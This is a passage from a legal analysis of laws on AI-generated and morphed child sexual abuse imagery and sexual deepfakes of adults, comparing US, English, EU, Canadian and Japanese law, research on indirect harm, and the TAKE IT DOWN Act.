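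The absence of abuse did help Mecham at sentencing. The trial judge had increased his recommended sentence on the ground that the images showed sadistic conduct. The Fifth Circuit held that the increase required an image of someone who appeared to be suffering pain at the time, and that sex involving an obviously adult body was not enough. This lowered the recommended range from 97–121 months to 63–78 months.

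### Keeping a morphed image private

These rulings disagree about possession, but none of them protects distribution. Zidel accepted that the state could ban distribution, the California court left that question open, and Anderson went to prison for distributing. The Supreme Court declined to settle the disagreement about possession when Mecham asked it to.

Zidel handed his own disc to the camp director, and a repair technician came across Mecham's collection. Both cases cast doubt on Duggan's assumption that only the possessor sees a privately held image. But courts that uphold possession bans still have to explain how an image harms a child who never learns of it.

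In the *Alabama Law Review*, Jason (2025) answers that pornography using an identifiable child violates her dignity, even if she never finds out or the image is poorly made. This covers those cases, but only by treating the making of the image as the injury, so no evidence could show that a particular image was harmless. The rule still requires a real child but otherwise works like a depiction-based one.

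Defendants may also argue that a right to privacy protects morphed images kept at home. *Stanley* protects obscene films there even though obscenity has no First Amendment protection elsewhere, and Costa left open whether a similar right might cover morphed images, because Mecham had not raised it. *Anderegg* makes the argument more tempting. The obvious reply is that the Seventh Circuit was considering images of children who did not exist, while *Osborne* allowed Ohio to search for pictures of real children in people's homes.

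### The training-data argument

Some campaigners believe that real children are involved even when nobody in the picture is recognisable. PACT's *Federal appeals court holds that home possession of AI-generated CSAM is constitutionally protected*, an advocacy group's response to *Anderegg*, points out that models such as Stable Diffusion are trained on existing images. If those include photographs of abuse, one could argue that every image the model produces exploits those children again.

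The best-known evidence that abuse images had entered training data came in December 2023 from David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied abuse of the internet. He examined LAION-5B, a list of more than five billion links to captioned online images. Developers had trained early versions of Stable Diffusion on parts of it. Thiel identified 3,226 suspected CSAM entries, and outside checks confirmed 1,008 of them. He thought the true number was probably much higher.

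LAION, the German non-profit that published the list, withdrew it that month. In August 2024 it released a new version without 2,236 links that it had matched against child-protection organisations' records. Removing the links could not change models that developers had already trained on the old version.

Thiel's finding is a strong reason to object to the dataset. Anyone who downloaded the linked pictures copied a record of a child's abuse, and the *Ferber* Court thought such copying makes the original harm worse. It is much harder to show that each image the model generates harms those children too.

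During training, each picture slightly adjusts the numbers that determine a model's output. The suspected entries were roughly one in 1.8 million of those on the list. Thiel himself wrote that a model might produce sexual images of children by combining separate things it had learned, although he thought the abuse images probably had some influence, particularly if the same picture appeared repeatedly. Colorado Legislative Council Staff also explain in a memo that a model can generate CSAM even if its training data contained none.

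The argument also covers too many images. If using a model harms the children in its training data, then generating a landscape with that model harms them too. A defender could reply that only sexual images of children make objectionable use of the abuse photographs, but would then have to identify those images by what they depict. The exception is an image that shows a recognisable victim, which section 2256(8)(C) already covers.

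The Supreme Court has not rejected this argument as it rejected the others about virtual CSAM. Wilder notes that the government's briefs in *Free Speech Coalition* did not claim that such images directly harm children. However, the Court did state that virtual CSAM "creates no victims by its production", so a prosecutor would have to persuade judges that this is no longer true.

Whether a ban on fully synthetic images is harm-based depends on how legislators write it. If they prohibit every realistic sexual image of a child because some models were trained on images of real children being abused, the rule is still depiction-based, since the prosecutor only has to prove what the image shows.

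Legislators could instead make the training data part of the offence. A prosecutor would then have to identify the model and version, prove that its training data included abuse images of an actual child, and show that those images contributed to the picture. Under *Ferber*, the defendant would also need some guilty knowledge, and few users know what a model was trained on. Even in *Anderegg*, where the government knew which program had allegedly made the images, it could not link them to an actual child. Such a law would also treat two identical pictures differently if only one came from a model trained on abuse images.

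### State laws

By January 2026, 28 states had banned the creation of AI-generated CSAM, according to a count by the government-relations firm MultiState cited in *How Maine is wading into the regulation of explicit AI-generated images* (Davis, 2026). The laws use two main kinds of wording. Some follow the federal morphing provision and require an identifiable child. Others cover anyone who appears to be a child, including children who do not exist. According to WashU Law's *Explicit Images*, many states have amended their statutes to apply whether or not anyone used a real child.

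"Appears to be" wording is risky unless the state also requires the image to be obscene, because the Supreme Court struck down that wording in 2002. "Identifiable child" wording is safer but doesn't cover invented children.

California's possession law uses a third formula. According to FindLaw's text of the statute, the offence at issue in *Gerber* now extends to AI-generated matter "the production of which involves the use of a person under 18". A prosecutor might argue that training a model on a child's photograph is a use of that child. But the offence still requires a picture of a minor "personally" engaging in or simulating sexual conduct, and the *Gerber* court read "personally" to mean that a real child must actually have done so.

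*Anderegg* concerned a federal statute, but the First Amendment limits states too. A Wisconsin prosecutor who charged someone under state law with keeping an obscene image of an invented child at home would face the same *Stanley* defence. Wisconsin's courts do not have to follow the Seventh Circuit, but they may well find its reasoning persuasive. If the image showed a recognisable child, the prosecutor could cite *Mecham* and *Hotaling*, and the defence would cite *Zidel*.

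## Laws that ban images of fictional children, and the evidence on indirect harm

In England, a person who generates a photorealistic sexual image of an invented child commits the same offence as one who copies a photograph of a real child. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the image is obscene or that the child exists. Canada also bans such images, and EU law requires member states to ban them, with some optional exceptions. Japan's child pornography law does not cover them.

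Legislators who ban sexual images of fictional children usually justify the ban by citing indirect harm. In *Ashcroft, Virtual Child Pornography and First Amendment Jurisprudence*, Liu defines this as harm to children other than the one shown, such as a child whom an offender grooms with the picture, and argues that preventing it is a compelling reason for a ban even if nobody used a real child to make the image. The US Supreme Court disagreed in 2002, but legislators and courts elsewhere have accepted weaker evidence than it demanded.

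### England and Wales

The Protection of Children Act 1978 originally covered only indecent photographs. Parliament added "pseudo-photographs" in 1994, when people were already assembling fake photographs on computers. The term covers any image that appears to be a photograph, however it was made. If the person shown gives the overall impression of being a child, the law treats the image as showing a child, even if parts of the body are plainly an adult's.

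Making or distributing an indecent pseudo-photograph carries up to ten years in prison, and possessing one carries up to five under a separate statute. In *R v Bowden* (2000) the Court of Appeal held that downloading an image counts as making it, so anyone who generates one faces the more serious charge. The picture does not have to show a sexual act. Jurors decide whether it is indecent by applying what they take to be recognised standards of propriety.

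Drawings, cartoons and other images that nobody would mistake for photographs come under the Coroners and Justice Act 2009. It created an offence of possessing a "prohibited image" of a child, expressly including an imaginary one. The image must meet three conditions:

- it is pornographic, meaning that its maker must be assumed to have produced it solely or mainly for sexual arousal;
- it is grossly offensive, disgusting or otherwise obscene;
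- it focuses on a child's genitals or anal region, or shows one of a list of sexual acts.

The maximum sentence is three years, and the Director of Public Prosecutions must consent to a prosecution. Films that the British Board of Film Classification has approved are exempt, unless someone has extracted a scene for sexual arousal. A drawing of a naked child in a suggestive pose may be lawful even though a photorealistic version would be illegal.

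In 2023, the British-based Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) applied both tests to 11,108 AI-generated images from one dark-web forum. Its analysts judged 2,562 to be criminal pseudo-photographs, which are realistic enough to fall under the stricter law, and 416 to be prohibited images.

When the Home Office consulted on the ban on drawings in 2007, it acknowledged that it knew of no research into whether such fantasy images lead people to abuse children, but Parliament still passed the ban.

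### The European Union

The EU's definition comes from the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2011/93/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2011), which sets minimum rules that member states must write into their own criminal law. It covers four kinds of material:

1. anything that visually depicts a child in real or simulated sexually explicit conduct;
2. depictions of a child's sexual organs for primarily sexual purposes;
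3. the same content showing a person who appears to be a child;
4. "realistic images" of a child in such conduct, or of a child's sexual organs, for primarily sexual purposes.

The last item covers photorealistic images of invented children. It excludes most drawings because they are not realistic, so each country decides for itself whether to ban them. German law, for example, punishes distributing fictional depictions but limits the possession offence to depictions of real or realistic events.

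One of the directive's recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain its purpose, states that child pornography "cannot be construed as the expression of an opinion". On that view, legislators have little free-speech interest to weigh against the ban.

The directive's article on *Offences concerning child pornography* gives member states two ways to narrow the ban. One lets them exempt pictures of a person who appears to be a child but was 18 or older at the time. This exemption can cover a young-looking adult actor. It doesn't cover test case 6, a figure who looks under 18 but whose maker states that it is an adult, because an invented figure has no actual age.

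States may also exempt a person who makes a realistic image and keeps it solely for private use, if there is no risk of dissemination and the maker did not use any of the other three kinds of material to produce it. The last condition is hard to apply to image generators, because a prosecutor could argue that anyone who uses a model trained on photographs of abuse has relied on those photographs. The drafters in 2011 were presumably thinking of someone who edits an existing photograph.

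The EU is now replacing the directive. The governments set out their negotiating position in the Council of the European Union's *The draft Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). It widened the definition from realistic images to include "reproductions or representations", so that it would cover deepfakes and later technology. It also kept the private-use exception and dropped the condition about dissemination. The Parliament took a harder line in June 2025, adopting its position by 599 votes to 2, with 62 abstentions. Its lead negotiator said that lifelike AI material would be treated the same as real material, according to the European Parliament's *Fight against child sexual abuse*, which also reports the vote.

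The two sides reached a provisional agreement on 22 June 2026 (European Parliament, *Combating child sexual abuse*, 2026). In *A turning point for protecting Europe's children online*, the lead negotiator, Lenaers (2026), wrote that possessing AI-generated abuse material had been a legal grey area in some member states and would become illegal across the EU. That description makes a private-use exception unlikely.

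The new directive is not yet law. A parliamentary committee approved the agreement on 4 November, according to the legislative tracker BILL's *Combating the sexual abuse and sexual exploitation of children*. *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026), published on 2 December by INHOPE, a network of hotlines that take reports of abuse images, states that Parliament and Council must still formally adopt the directive. The 2011 definition applies until they do and member states change their own laws. The EU's new ban on certain AI systems that generate CSAM also uses that definition.

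### Canada

John Robin Sharpe had written stories about the sexual abuse of boys and kept photographs of naked boys. Prosecutors charged him with possessing child pornography, which under Canadian law includes a picture of someone "depicted as being" under 18. Two British Columbia courts held that the possession offence violated his freedom of expression.

In *R v Sharpe* (2001), the Supreme Court of Canada reversed the lower court's decision. Chief Justice McLachlin read "person" in the definition of child pornography to include imaginary people, so the definition covers drawings, and a figure's age is judged by how old it would look to a reasonable viewer. Seaton's lawyers asked American courts to reject this reading.

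Canada's constitution lets the government limit free expression if it can justify the limit. McLachlin held that Parliament needed a "reasoned apprehension of harm" from possession, meaning a rational basis in evidence and experience for fearing it, but not scientific proof. She accepted that child pornography can strengthen offenders' distorted beliefs about children, incite some of them to offend, and help them groom victims. She also accepted that a ban on possession helps police reduce production. Her fifth ground, that children are abused to make the pictures, applies only to pictures made using a real child.

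The trial judge had found that highly erotic material incites some paedophiles to offend and helps others relieve sexual tension, and that nobody could say which effect was greater. An American court applying the *Free Speech Coalition* standard would probably have found this evidence too weak to justify a ban. McLachlin thought legislatures could act even when scientific opinion was divided, because human behaviour is often too complicated for precise proof.

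Six of the nine judges nevertheless made two exceptions. One protects written or visual material that the accused alone created and keeps only for himself, such as a diary or a private drawing. The other protects recordings of lawful sexual activity that the accused made or appears in, with everyone's consent and for private use only. The majority thought punishing people for private works of their own imagination came too close to punishing thoughts and prevented very little harm.

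Whether someone who types a request into a generator creates the image "alone" is debatable. A court could treat the software as a tool, like a pencil. But the court could also distinguish a drawing from an image that looks like evidence of a crime, especially if the model was trained on photographs of actual children. The privacy argument applies to both kinds of image, but the argument that private works cause little harm is weaker for an image that police could mistake for real abuse.

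Sharpe went back to trial, where the judge acquitted him over the stories and convicted him over the photographs. In 2005 Canada's Parliament replaced the defence of artistic merit with a defence for material that has a legitimate purpose, including art, and does not pose an undue risk of harm to anyone under 18.

### Japan

Japan's 1999 law on child pornography protects actual people under 18. In 2014 legislators made it a crime to possess child pornography to satisfy one's sexual curiosity, but they left manga, animation and computer graphics of invented children outside the definition. Publishers and artists had opposed including them. Legislators also dropped a proposal that the government study whether such works lead to abuse.

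Japan's rule covers images of real children in any medium. In 2020 the Supreme Court of Japan upheld the conviction of a man who had made computer graphics from old nude photographs of a real girl, even though she had grown up by the time he made them. The US morphing provision takes a similar approach.

Japan's general obscenity law bans distributing obscene pictures, including drawings, but not keeping them for private use. Japan allows much the same private possession as the *Anderegg* ruling, but through the limits of its statute rather than a constitutional right.

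The table shows how each system treats images with no real child in them.

| Legal system | Photorealistic image | Drawing | Image that its maker keeps private |
|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | Illegal if indecent | Illegal to possess if it meets the three conditions in the 2009 Act | No exception |
| EU minimum rules (2011) | Illegal | Left to member states unless realistic | Member states may exempt it |
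| Canada | Illegal if it shows explicit sexual activity, or mainly a child's sexual organs for a sexual purpose | Same rule | Lawful if the accused alone created it, though the position of AI images is uncertain |
| Japan | Outside the child pornography law | Outside the child pornography law | Lawful |

### The argument from indirect harm

The usual case for banning images of fictional children has four premises:

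1. Offenders use the images to groom children.
2. The images make abuse seem normal to the people who view them.
3. Viewing leads some people to abuse a child.
4. Police lose time searching for children who do not exist.

If one of these effects is large enough, and a ban would reduce it, legislators have a reason to ban the images that does not depend on harm to the child depicted. The two premises rest on different kinds of evidence.

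**Grooming.** Some offenders show children sexual images. The judges in *Anderegg* called this well known and cited several cases, but how often it happens is harder to say. *The Use of Pornography During the Commission of Sexual Offenses* (Langevin and Curnoe, 2004) examined 561 sexual offenders, nearly all men. Of these, 96 had used pornography during their offences, and 55% of those 96 had shown it to their victims, which is roughly one in eleven of all the offenders studied. The pornography was not necessarily of children, and an offender without synthetic images might have used adult pornography instead, so the study cannot show whether a ban on synthetic images would have prevented any of these crimes.

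A narrower offence can also deal directly with adults who show sexual images to children. Anderegg still faces a charge of transferring obscene material to a minor, and England punishes adults who make a child look at sexual images for their own gratification. A wider ban might still let police act before an offender approaches a child.

The closest thing to a direct test of normalisation is an experiment by Paul and Linz (2008), *The Effects of Exposure to Virtual Child Pornography on Viewer Cognitions and Attitudes Toward Deviant Sexual Behavior*. They showed students pornography with adult performers who looked either under age or older. The students then saw non-sexual pictures of girls followed by words to recognise. Those who had watched the younger-looking performers recognised sexual words faster, which suggests that they had begun to associate girls with sex. But they did not become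 more accepting of child pornography or of sex with children.

The experiment can establish causation because the researchers controlled what each group saw. But it measured a brief effect in students, whereas the people of most concern are already attracted to children and may view such images for years. Researchers could not ethically run the same experiment on them with realistic abuse images.

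Surveys of people who seek out abuse images are more worrying. In *Risk Factors for Child Sexual Abuse Material Users Contacting Children Online*, Insoll and colleagues (2022) report an anonymous survey of people searching for such material on the dark web. Of 1,546 respondents, 42% said they had sought contact with a child online after viewing it, and 58% said they were afraid that viewing might lead them to commit a sexual act with a child. The respondents chose to take part, and nobody could check their answers. The survey also had no comparison group of similar people who had not viewed such images, so it cannot show how many respondents would have sought contact with children anyway.

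**Escalation.** The Council of the European Union asserts in its draft that viewing abuse material, whether the abuse shown is real or merely realistic, is "often the first step towards hands-on abuse". Defenders of this claim can point to many convicted offenders who have done both. In a 2021 report, the US Sentencing Commission, which writes federal sentencing guidelines, found that 43.9% of people sentenced for possessing child pornography had engaged in "aggravating conduct" before or during that offence (quoted in a footnote to *Anderegg*, in Law.co's text of the ruling). Aggravating conduct covers sexual abuse and some sexual offences without physical contact.

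That figure does not show that the images came first, because some of these men may have abused a child years before they downloaded anything. The men were also all caught by police and charged, and investigators have good reason to prioritize suspects who have access to children.

Seto, Hanson and Babchishin (2011), in *Contact Sexual Offending by Men With Online Sexual Offenses*, pooled earlier studies of online offenders, most of whom had offences involving child pornography. About 12% of the 4,464 men in 21 samples had a previous contact offence in official records. In six smaller samples that included the men's own accounts, 55% of 523 men admitted one. The gap shows that official records miss much of the abuse, but some of the men gave their accounts during treatment or polygraph testing and may not be typical.

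Studies that follow offenders forward in time are more useful for judging escalation. Seto and colleagues combined nine such samples, which followed 2,630 men for one and a half to six years. About 2% committed a new contact offence that authorities learned of, and 3.4% committed a new child pornography offence. The Sentencing Commission reported in 2021 that 4.3% of 1,093 offenders released or put on probation in 2015 were rearrested for a sexual offence within three years. The true rates are higher, since many victims never report abuse. Prison, supervision and treatment may also have stopped some men from reoffending.

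Even in a study that follows people over time, it is hard to separate the effect of the images from the effect of the interest that led someone to seek them out. A man with a strong sexual interest in children is more likely than other men to view such images and more likely to abuse a child, even if viewing them has no effect on him. The *Anderegg* judges quoted a study by Williams and colleagues (2009) that makes this point about fantasy: it may encourage the behaviour, replay past behaviour, or share a cause with it, such as sex drive.

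The Sentencing Commission stated in its 2012 report, which the judges also quoted, that most research suggested that viewing child pornography does not "cause" sex offences in the absence of other risk factors. Kingston and colleagues (2008) followed 341 men who had already abused children. Among those at higher risk, men who used pornography often were more likely to reoffend, while frequency made little difference among those at low risk. Men who used pornography depicting children or violence were more likely to reoffend at every level of risk. Seeing the images may therefore make a small group of people more dangerous and have little effect on most others. These findings are correlations, although Kingston and colleagues adjusted for other known risk factors.

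Nearly all of this research concerns images of real children. Some offenders value those images because the abuse really happened, and synthetic images may affect them less. But a generator can produce any number of new images tailored to one person's fantasies, which might affect that person more. Studies of older collections cannot show whether synthetic images have a weaker or stronger effect than real ones.

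The last premise, about investigators' time, depends on how many synthetic images reach investigators and how long each one takes to check, not on the psychology of offenders.

AI-generated abuse imagery is increasing fast, but it was still a small part of the IWF's work in 2025. The IWF recorded 3,440 AI-generated videos that year, a 265-fold increase from a base of only 13. Lenaers also cites a 154% rise in the IWF's reports of realistic AI-generated images in 2025. The IWF confirmed abuse imagery of all kinds in 312,030 reports that year.

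The US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which receives reports from technology companies, counted about 4,700 reports connected with generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and more than a million in 2025. Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that the great majority of the 2025 reports came from Amazon, which had found suspected abuse images in material it had collected to train AI models. Because Amazon's reports concern training material rather than AI output, the 2025 total is far too high to use as a count of synthetic images.

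None of these organisations has published how many hours investigators lose to synthetic images, but the total workload is very large. According to European Commission figures in EUbusiness' *Agreement on EU rules to combat child sexual abuse*, companies' reports of online child abuse contained 61.8 million files. Even a small proportion of convincing fakes would add a lot of work.

But a ban saves police time only if it reduces the number of fakes in circulation. Police who find a realistic picture still have to check whether a child needs rescue, even if the picture is illegal whether or not the child is real. The ban certainly makes prosecution easier, because prosecutors no longer have to prove that the child is real.

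### The substitution hypothesis

Synthetic images might also reduce abuse, if some people use them instead of offending or instead of looking at pictures of real children. In *Pornography and Sex Crimes in the Czech Republic*, Diamond, Jozifkova and Weiss (2011) compared police figures from before and after the fall of communism in 1989, when pornography of every kind suddenly became available. Reported sexual abuse of children fell after the change, although possessing child pornography was not a crime there until 2007. They suggested that artificially produced material might serve the same purpose without using real children.

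This is weak evidence of a benefit. Policing, family life and people's willingness to report crimes all changed in the same years, and national figures cannot show whether the men who used pornography were the ones who refrained from abuse. In the United States, confirmed cases of child sexual abuse fell by about 60% between 1992 and 2010, while the internet made abuse images far easier to find. The images therefore probably did not cause a large overall rise in abuse, but the decline does not show that they prevented any.

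*Exploring the Ownership of Child-Like Sex Dolls* (Harper and Lievesley, 2022) surveyed 85 doll owners who were attracted to children and 120 people with the same attraction who did not own a doll. Dolls are a reasonable comparison because they also involve no real child, and the Council's draft encourages member states to ban them for similar reasons. Owners were less preoccupied with sex and reported less arousal at hypothetical scenes of abuse, but they expected to enjoy sexual encounters with children more than non-owners did. Each side of the argument could cite part of this result. Because the study did not assign dolls at random, the two groups may have differed before the owners acquired them.

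Synthetic images show no sign so far of displacing real ones. The IWF's total of confirmed reports rose by about 7% in 2025, when AI-generated videos surged. But the total partly reflects how hard its analysts search, and a year is a short time to judge a market.

### Punishment without a victim

Many objections to these laws would remain even if the evidence for indirect harm were stronger. One is that the law punishes everyone who makes or possesses these images because of what some of them might do. On this view, a person who generates an image of an invented child and deletes it has injured nobody, and most people convicted of possession are not known to commit a contact offence afterwards.

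Legislators often punish conduct that only creates a risk. Drunk driving, for example, is a crime even if the driver gets home safely. Researchers have measured how much alcohol increases the risk of a crash, and legislators can use that evidence to set the limit. No comparable figure exists for synthetic images. A defender of the ban can reply that child abuse is so serious that even a small increase in risk justifies the ban, particularly since a photorealistic sexual image of a child has so little value.

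That reply is less convincing for drawings and fiction. In 2012, after a long public case, the Supreme Court of Sweden acquitted a manga translator whom two lower courts had convicted over 39 drawings on his computer. It found that in all but one, a viewer could not mistake the figures for real children, and that punishing him for those drawings would restrict free expression more than the law's purpose required. The remaining drawing was realistic enough to fall under the law, but the court found that his work justified having it.

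The premises about harm also apply less well to drawings. Cartoons do not send police searching for a child who doesn't exist, or make it harder to prove that other pictures are real. The grooming premise is weak too, for the reason the US Supreme Court gave in 2002. The remaining claim is that drawings change how their viewers think or act. The Home Office had no research supporting it in 2007, and studies of photographs are a poor substitute. On the present evidence, a legislature that accepts *Sharpe*'s standard can reasonably fear harm from photorealistic images. To ban drawings as well, it has to rely much more on the view that some depictions are wrong in themselves. The 2009 Act comes close to making this reliance explicit, because it requires a jury to find the images disgusting, grossly offensive or obscene.

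## Sharing fake sexual images of adults: consent, intent and proof of harm

A woman can lawfully sell a nude photograph of herself online. If her former boyfriend posts one that she had sent only to him, he commits a crime in most of the United States, even if the two pictures show exactly the same thing.

Laws on sexual images of adults focus on the person shown because an adult can consent to appear in such an image and a child cannot. These laws can also be justified without predicting what viewers will do next, since the injury falls on the person shown. Legislators must still decide whether sharing an image without consent is enough for a crime, or whether a prosecutor must also prove that the accused intended or caused harm.

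### State rulings on real photographs

American courts worked out most of the constitutional arguments in cases about real photographs and videos. By May 2025 the highest courts of six states (Illinois, Indiana, Minnesota, Nebraska, Texas and Vermont) had upheld laws against sharing such images without consent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025).

In *State v. VanBuren* (2018), a woman had sent nude pictures of herself to a man over Facebook. Rebekah VanBuren, who had been involved with him, found them in his account, posted them on his public page and tagged the woman. The Vermont Supreme Court refused to declare such images a new category of unprotected speech, so the state's law had to pass strict scrutiny. The court upheld the law because it served a compelling interest in privacy and covered only deliberate, harmful disclosures of private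 images.

Bethany Austin's motive was less clear. She found nude pictures of a neighbour among her fiancé's messages. When the engagement ended and he blamed her, she sent his family a letter with her side of the story and the pictures. Illinois law did not require prosecutors to prove that she wanted to hurt the neighbour. In *People v. Austin* (2019) the Illinois Supreme Court upheld the law anyway, reasoning that the victim suffers the same harm whatever the sender's motive.

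The Illinois court applied only intermediate scrutiny, partly because it thought the law regulated an invasion of privacy rather than the content of speech. That is hard to reconcile with *Reed*, because deciding whether the law applies requires checking whether the picture is sexual. Two justices dissented. The other courts in the table applied strict scrutiny.

| Case | Scrutiny | Proof of motive or harm | Other elements that narrowed the law |
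|---|---|---|---|
| *VanBuren* (Vermont, 2018) | Strict | Intent to harm, harass, intimidate, threaten or coerce, and a disclosure that would harm a reasonable person | No consent; expectation of privacy; exceptions for public or commercial nudity and matters of public concern |
| *Austin* (Illinois, 2019) | Intermediate | None | No consent; circumstances showing that the image was meant to stay private |
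| *Casillas* (Minnesota, 2020) | Strict | None for the basic offence | No consent; expectation of privacy; a list of exemptions |
| *Ex parte Jones* (Texas, 2021, not binding as precedent) | Strict | Actual harm to the person shown | No consent; expectation of privacy; a guilty state of mind about both, which the court read into the law |
| *Katz* (Indiana, 2022) | Strict | None | No consent; the sender received the image from the person shown or recorded it in that person's presence |

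Three of these five laws survived in court without requiring a bad motive or proof of harm, so the courts evidently did not think the Constitution always requires either. But all five depended in some way on the image having a private origin. Indiana's did so indirectly, by covering only images that the sender had received from the person shown or had recorded face to face.

Vermont's Supreme Court upheld the state's law but dismissed the charge against VanBuren in 2019, because the state had not shown that the woman could reasonably expect the man who received her pictures to keep them private.

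A prosecutor could rarely prove this element for a fake. If somebody makes a nude from a portrait on a woman's company website, the portrait was already public and the body is not hers.

### An image that reveals nothing true

A fake sexual image does not reveal the person's real body, so legislators who want to ban it cannot rely on the usual privacy argument that people have the right to decide who sees their bodies. They need a different explanation of the harm.

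They could rely on the image's falsehood. Viewers may believe that the woman really posed, and the damage then resembles defamation, as Judge Sutton argued about morphed images of children. This account works for convincing fakes that somebody passes off as real, but works badly when everybody knows the image is fake. In June 2026 federal authorities seized CFAKE.com and SOCFAKE.com, which carried hundreds of thousands of sexual fakes of famous women, according to the US Department of Justice's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*. Given the sites' names, few visitors can have been deceived.

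Alternatively, legislators could treat it as a wrong to use someone's recognisable face in a sexual picture without permission, whether or not anyone believes the picture is real. American officials seem to hold some version of this view. One defended the June seizure by appealing to "basic principles of consent and human dignity", according to the Council of Europe's *Domain names publishing nude digital forgeries of famous women seized*, although another spoke of personal privacy.

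The dignity argument covers labelled fakes, but its limits are unclear. An obscene cartoon or an explicit story about a real person also uses that person sexually without permission. In *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a well-known preacher could not recover damages for emotional distress over a parody advertisement that portrayed him as having had drunken sex with his mother. No reasonable reader would have taken it as fact. The case concerned a public figure and a civil claim, so it does not settle what a state may do about fakes of private people. But it suggests that a law aimed only at humiliation would face constitutional problems if it covered political mockery.

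The evidence of harm from real images applies to fake ones much better than the privacy argument does. *Take It Down or Take It Too Far?* (Greeno, 2025) describes the case of Rana Ayyub, an Indian investigative journalist whose face somebody put on a pornographic video in 2018. Although the video was fake, she vomited when she saw it, people shared it more than 40,000 times, and the harassment she already faced grew worse.

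A court could therefore accept that the government has a compelling interest in stopping realistic fakes, but it would still have to ask whether the law is narrow enough. A law on fakes cannot use an expectation of privacy to narrow its reach, so it must rely on other elements.

### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

The US Congress, in the *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), made it a federal crime to knowingly publish a "digital forgery" of an identifiable adult online. A digital forgery is an intimate image, made or altered with software, that a reasonable person would find "indistinguishable from an authentic visual depiction". The prosecutor must also prove four things:

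1. The person shown did not consent to publication.
2. That person had not voluntarily exposed "what is depicted" in a public or commercial setting.
3. What is depicted is not a matter of public concern.
4. The publisher intended to cause harm, or the publication did harm the person shown, whether psychologically, financially or in reputation.

The maximum sentence is two years. The parallel offence for real images replaces the first condition with a reasonable expectation of privacy, the test that the state courts had approved.

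Consent has to be voluntary and free from fraud or coercion. Agreeing to have an image made does not count as agreeing to its publication, and neither does sending it to one person. A woman who lets her boyfriend generate a fake nude of her as a joke can still be a victim if he posts it.

The second condition is a problem for people who work in pornography. Miers, in *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, points out that "what is depicted" could mean the body parts shown rather than the particular image, which would leave any performer who has ever sold nude photographs without protection. This reading makes even less sense for a fake, because a performer who sold photographs of herself never exposed the invented scene. But the wording allows it, and a court unsure how far a criminal statute reaches may resolve the doubt in the defendant's favour.

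Miers also fears that prosecutors could treat general moral offence as harm. That is unlikely where they rely on actual harm, because the Act specifies harm "to the identifiable individual". Her objection is stronger where they rely on intended harm, because that wording does not specify a victim. Another weakness is that the Act sets no minimum severity of harm. Whether someone who posts a fake without meaning any harm commits a crime may therefore depend on how easily the victim is distressed.

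It is also unclear what counts as publishing, because the Act does not define the word. The Congressional Research Service notes that it ordinarily means making something generally known. A court could decide that sending a fake to one person by direct message is not publishing, although at least one federal court has read the word more broadly under a different section of the same statute.

The Act separately punishes threats to publish a fake sexual image of an adult if the purpose is to intimidate, coerce, extort or cause mental distress. The maximum sentence is 18 months in prison. The Act exempts people who publish images of themselves, and good-faith disclosures to police, in court, or for medical or educational purposes.

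#### When the person shown is under 18

For a digital forgery of a minor, Congress dropped all four conditions. The prosecutor must instead prove that the defendant intended either to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the minor, or to arouse or gratify anyone's sexual desire. The maximum prison sentence rises to three years.

This offence covers some images that other federal laws do not, although Greeno doubts that it adds much, since it excludes anything that already counts as child pornography or falls under section 1466A. Federal child pornography law requires sexually explicit conduct, and Miers notes that simple nudity usually does not meet that requirement. The Act's definition of an intimate image, however, includes one that merely shows uncovered genitals. A fake nude of a classmate, with nothing else sexual about it, may therefore be a crime only under the new offence.

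Miers argues that the rule abandons the distinction in *Free Speech Coalition* between real and fictional children. This seems mistaken, because the Act protects only identifiable individuals, not invented children. Her worry that it would cover teenagers who forward a picture out of curiosity also overlooks the purpose requirement. A pupil who passes on a fake because everyone else has seen it may have neither of the purposes the Act requires. A victim's parents would see this as a defect, because the picture spreads just as far whatever the pupil's purpose.

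### Removal within 48 hours

Since 19 May 2026 the Act has also required websites and apps that mainly host users' content to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, and to make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The requester must sign the request, say where the image appears, state a good-faith belief that it is not consensual and give contact details. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, can penalise a platform that does not reasonably comply.

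A platform's duty to remove images is wider than the crime. The requester does not have to show harm, and as Greeno observes, the exception for matters of public concern does not apply. The duty probably covers fakes, because the Act defines a digital forgery as a type of "intimate visual depiction". A platform could argue otherwise, since this part of the Act refers only to intimate visual depictions and never mentions digital forgeries, but the definition makes that argument weak.

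Critics object more strongly to the removal duty than to the criminal offence. Eric Goldman, a law professor who added comments to Miers's article, compares it with the system for removing pirated material under US copyright law. A copyright owner's representative must declare, under penalty of perjury, that he has authority to act, and a user whose post is removed can contest the removal. The TAKE IT DOWN Act has neither safeguard. A platform has two days to work out who is in the picture, whether the requester is that person and whether she agreed to publication. The Act protects a platform from liability if it removes a lawful image in good faith, but the FTC may act if it keeps an unlawful one, so most platforms will presumably remove whatever anybody reports.

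President Trump encouraged the suspicion that politicians would exploit this when he told Congress, "I'm going to use that bill for myself too". Miers mentions an AI-generated video of Trump kissing Elon Musk's feet. The Act does not cover that video, because it is not intimate, but a cautious platform might take it down anyway.

FIRE, a free-speech group, compares the Act to two earlier laws that suffered setbacks in the Supreme Court, including the ban on virtual CSAM. The comparison does not fit the criminal offence, which requires a real victim and several other elements, but it fits the removal duty better because people can use that duty to suppress lawful images.

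Supporters answer that these images have almost no value as speech. ARI's *Memorandum TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), from an advocacy group, argues that the Act serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored. The six state rulings support this view of the criminal offence, but they offer much less support for the removal duty because the laws in those cases had nothing comparable. The deadline for removal should be short, since a victim gains little if the image comes down after many people have copied it, but the need for speed doesn't justify letting people make false requests without penalty. Congress could have punished knowingly false requests without delaying honest ones, and a court applying strict scrutiny would probably ask why it didn't.

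Greeno also points out that the Act exempts email but not encrypted messaging services such as Signal and WhatsApp, which cannot read the messages they carry and so cannot find an image to delete. These services could argue that the duty covers only images "published" on a platform and that a private message is not published. But "published" is undefined, and the criminal offence depends on the same word.

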